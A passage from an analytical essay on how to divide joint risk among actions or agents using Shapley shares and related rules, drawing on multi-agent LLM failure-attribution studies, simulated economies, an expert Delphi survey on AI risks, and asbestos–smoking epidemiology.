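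Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In one system, the investigator identified 52 percent of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8 percent of those in the first third. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this is because later steps inherit an earlier mistake and so can look worse than the step where it occurred. Looking inside the model has not solved the problem by itself. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's internal representations only weakly separate the steps that cause failures from the rest, and trained another model to sharpen the difference.

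The language models in the TraceElephant tests, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the people who mark the correct answers sometimes disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues report agreement of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was decisive, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They measured this before the annotators discussed the uncertain cases.

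Even a perfect score would not show how to divide a joint risk, because TraceElephant places the failure at the earliest step after which it could not be avoided. If one agent makes a mistake and a second is responsible for catching it but doesn't, TraceElephant places the failure at the second agent's check. In the three-step organisation, this rule would blame the AI system that checks decisions for an error by the system that makes them. The rule therefore assigns the whole interaction of A with B to B, although it may be a sensible way to find what to repair next.

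*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* also uses a different method when a run fails, proposing Shapley shares only for successful runs and a search for the first error in failed ones. A failed run scores zero in this scheme, so there is no reward to divide. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

### Simulated economies, markets and social networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) divided a risk among hundreds of actions in simulated societies. They studied an economy and a financial market with 10 language-model agents each, and a social network with 20. They measured risk by how unpredictable inflation had become in the economy, how unpredictable share prices had become in the market, and how far apart the agents' beliefs were in the network. They defined an extreme event as the risk passing a threshold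 set by experts.

To calculate v(S), they repeated the actions in S exactly as recorded and replaced all the others with actions that experts considered safe. A typical run of the economy had about 340 actions, too many to try every combination, so they estimated the shares from samples. In a smaller version with 20 actions, they could compare these estimates with the exact shares. A thousand samples usually gave nearly the same proportions as the exact shares, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical.

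They then replaced the actions with the largest shares and ran the simulation again. This table gives the average fall in risk across the five language models they tested.

| Simulation | Three largest shares replaced | Ten largest shares replaced | Ten random actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 20% | 37% | 5% |
| Market | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Social network | 11% | 22% | 7% |

On average, replacing the actions with the largest shares reduced the risk much more than replacing actions at random. It also usually reduced the risk more than the other attribution methods in the comparison did. In one case, however, the economy run by the model Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions with the largest shares increased the risk by 32 percent, although replacing three at random increased it by 86 percent.

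The researchers changed a run they had already analysed, so these results don't show whether restricting the same agents would prevent the next crash. Their method of calculating v(S) also ignores how agents respond to one another. If an agent sold its shares in response to a price fall, and that sale stays in S, the agent still sells even when the fall doesn't happen.

The timing of the risk matters for delegation, however. In the simulated economy, the shares of the actions in roughly the first third of a run typically summed to nine tenths of the threshold, long before the extreme event. In the market, most of the risk appeared just before the crash. A board that watches only the current level of risk would have much less warning in a system like the simulated economy, because the actions that matter most have already been taken.

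### Shares from a single record

When nobody can run the system again, the record of one run may still contain some of the information needed to divide the risk. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to trace each scored point in a team's final answer back to the statements it relied on. If a point needs evidence from one agent and a conclusion from another, each gets half the credit. An agent that only reworded the evidence gets none if the point stands without the rewording.

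On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, the resulting shares ranked the agents much as exact Shapley shares did, with a rank correlation of 0.814. Removing one agent at a time gave a correlation of only 0.575. The method needed about 14 language model calls per question, compared with about 96 for the exact calculation. But the agents in this test worked on separate parts of each answer, so there were no interactions to divide.

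Jiang and colleagues also studied four workflows where the agents did depend on each other. No true shares were available, so they corrupted each agent's work and measured how far the team's score fell. The estimated shares matched the pattern of losses well for moderate and severe corruption, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but less well for mild corruption, at 0.61. Some agents that contributed little to the answer could still make the whole workflow fail when corrupted.

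A share of the useful work is therefore a poor substitute for a share of the risk. Step C, letting the reserve staff go, produces no statement that a later agent could use, so it would not appear in the record.

### Institutions that cannot be run again

Delegation across an institution or a society can be run only once. An organisation that takes steps A, B and C in that order goes through four of the eight possible combinations, including the one with no steps. With twenty steps, it would go through 21 of more than a million, and the remaining values of v(S) would be for organisations that never existed.

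Other organisations may have taken other combinations of steps, but a researcher would need data on a great many of them to compare the risks. Suppose the baseline risk is zero, organisations that have taken only A face a 2 percent risk, and those that have also let their reserve staff go face a 5 percent risk. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the researcher would need nearly 600 organisations in each group. Detecting the 6 percentage points of risk that arise only from all three steps together would take about 690 organisations for each of the eight possible combinations of steps, or about 5,500 in total.

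Even these figures assume that chance decided which organisations took which steps. But an organisation that keeps its reserve staff is probably more careful in other ways, so a simple comparison would overstate how much protection the staff provide.

The steps also influence one another. A researcher can change one step in a replay and hold the others fixed, but in an institution, taking A may lead to B and C. The competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment would soon push most firms beyond A. To estimate the risk of A alone, an analyst has to imagine what stops the firm there, such as a legal ban, a cautious board or a shortage of money. Each of these might change the risk differently.

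People also mean different things by a lasting loss of control. If it means that people could not take back the work within a week, losing the reserve staff is a large part of the danger. With a five-year limit, the organisation has time to hire and train replacements, so C may add very little. The payment experiment avoided this problem by counting dollars. Experts chose the threshold for the simulated societies, and other experts could have chosen a different one.

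An organisation can still measure some parts of the risk without waiting for a disaster. It could plant known errors among the AI system's decisions, as Sharma planted faults in messages, and count how many the human and AI checkers catch. It could also have the reserve staff take over for a day. These tests would improve estimates of how A interacts with B and C, but they cover only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test.

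### What expert surveys can supply

Where experiments are impossible, researchers often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 specialists about 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. One of the risks was the loss of human agency, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems; 127 of the specialists said they had expertise in it.

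The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable harm such as permanent authoritarian rule. The experts estimated that, without further measures by organisations and governments, the chance of catastrophe within five years was 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical and affordable measures, they estimated that the chance was still above 10 percent for five risks and 5 percent or more for all 24, including the loss of agency.

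These figures cannot fill in a table of joint risks because the experts judged each risk separately. Saeri and colleagues warn that the survey did not assess the joint probability of catastrophes, which are likely to be correlated. The list also put overlapping risks into separate categories, so the same disaster could be counted under the loss of agency, the concentration of power and competition between developers. The scale suits attacks and accidents better than gradual social change, which is harder to measure in deaths or dollars.

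The numbers may also be too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Earlier research also found that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do.

The comparison between the two scenarios is closer to what a decision-maker needs. With the extra measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between developers was about 10 percentage points lower, at 7 percent. This compares two whole plans without dividing the risk into shares. But the survey deliberately described the measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

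Saeri and colleagues also asked who was responsible for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities got a typical rating of 4 or 5, while users and affected members of the public mostly got 2 or 3. The ratings combine what an actor ought to do, what it is able to do and how far it contributes to the harm. They don't have to add up to a fixed total, so several actors can be primarily responsible for the same risk. A court could use the ratings as evidence about fault, but not to divide damages.

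A survey could ask about combinations of steps instead. The three-step organisation would need seven questions, which a panel could answer in an afternoon. With twenty steps, the panel would have to limit itself to pairs of steps or to the few plans under serious discussion.

### How an error in one risk spreads

The risk of the full set is probably the hardest to estimate, because it includes every interaction. Suppose the panel agrees on the other figures but thinks v(ABC), the risk with all three steps, could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

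| | v(ABC) = 10 | v(ABC) = 18 | v(ABC) = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share of A | 5.8 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Shapley share of B | 3.3 | 6 | 13.3 |
| Shapley share of C | 0.8 | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| C's part of the total | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Last-in contribution of A | 9 | 17 | 39 |
| Last-in contribution of B | 5 | 13 | 35 |
| Last-in contribution of C | 1 | 9 | 31 |

Each last-in contribution changes by the full 30 points, because it is the total minus a fixed figure. Each Shapley share changes by 10 points, because each step comes last in a third of the orders. First-in contributions don't change, because they leave out the combination that nobody can estimate.

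The Shapley shares have a narrower range because the calculation spreads the same uncertainty over three departments, not because the board knows more. When A and B are in place and letting the reserve staff go would save the equivalent of 5 points, the board should do so if v(ABC) is below 14 and refuse if it is higher. The last-in range of 1 to 31 makes it obvious that the board doesn't know which applies.

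An error in v(ABC) moves all three Shapley shares equally, so the ranking of the steps stays the same, but errors in other combinations can change it. Suppose the risk of A and C together is 12 points instead of 5. B's share then falls from 6 to 3.7 and C's rises from 3.5 to 4.7, so C overtakes B. An organisation that took its steps in the order A, B, C never had A and C in place without B, so it could not tell from its own records which figure is right.

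If all seven estimates are uncertain, some of the errors cancel out. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard deviation is 1 point for an equal share, 2 for a Shapley share, 3 for a first-in contribution and about 4.2 for a last-in contribution. Errors that the panel makes in the same direction do not cancel. If the panel estimates every risk at twice its true value, every share doubles too, but each step's percentage of the total stays the same. Percentage shares can therefore be right even when the total is badly wrong, as long as the errors are proportional.

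The studies of asbestos and smoking show how large the uncertainty can be with real data. The published risks are enough to calculate what share of the extra lung cancer among people with both exposures each rule would assign to asbestos.

| Study | Last-in contribution of asbestos | Shapley share of asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 81% | 45% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, with asbestosis | 74% | 46% |
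| Ngamwong and colleagues, patient-control studies | 40% | 24% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, without asbestosis | 31% | 25% |

Smoking has the larger Shapley share in every row, so the ranking holds here too. But a compensation fund that used these shares would charge the asbestos companies for about a quarter of the extra cancers or for nearly half, depending on the study.
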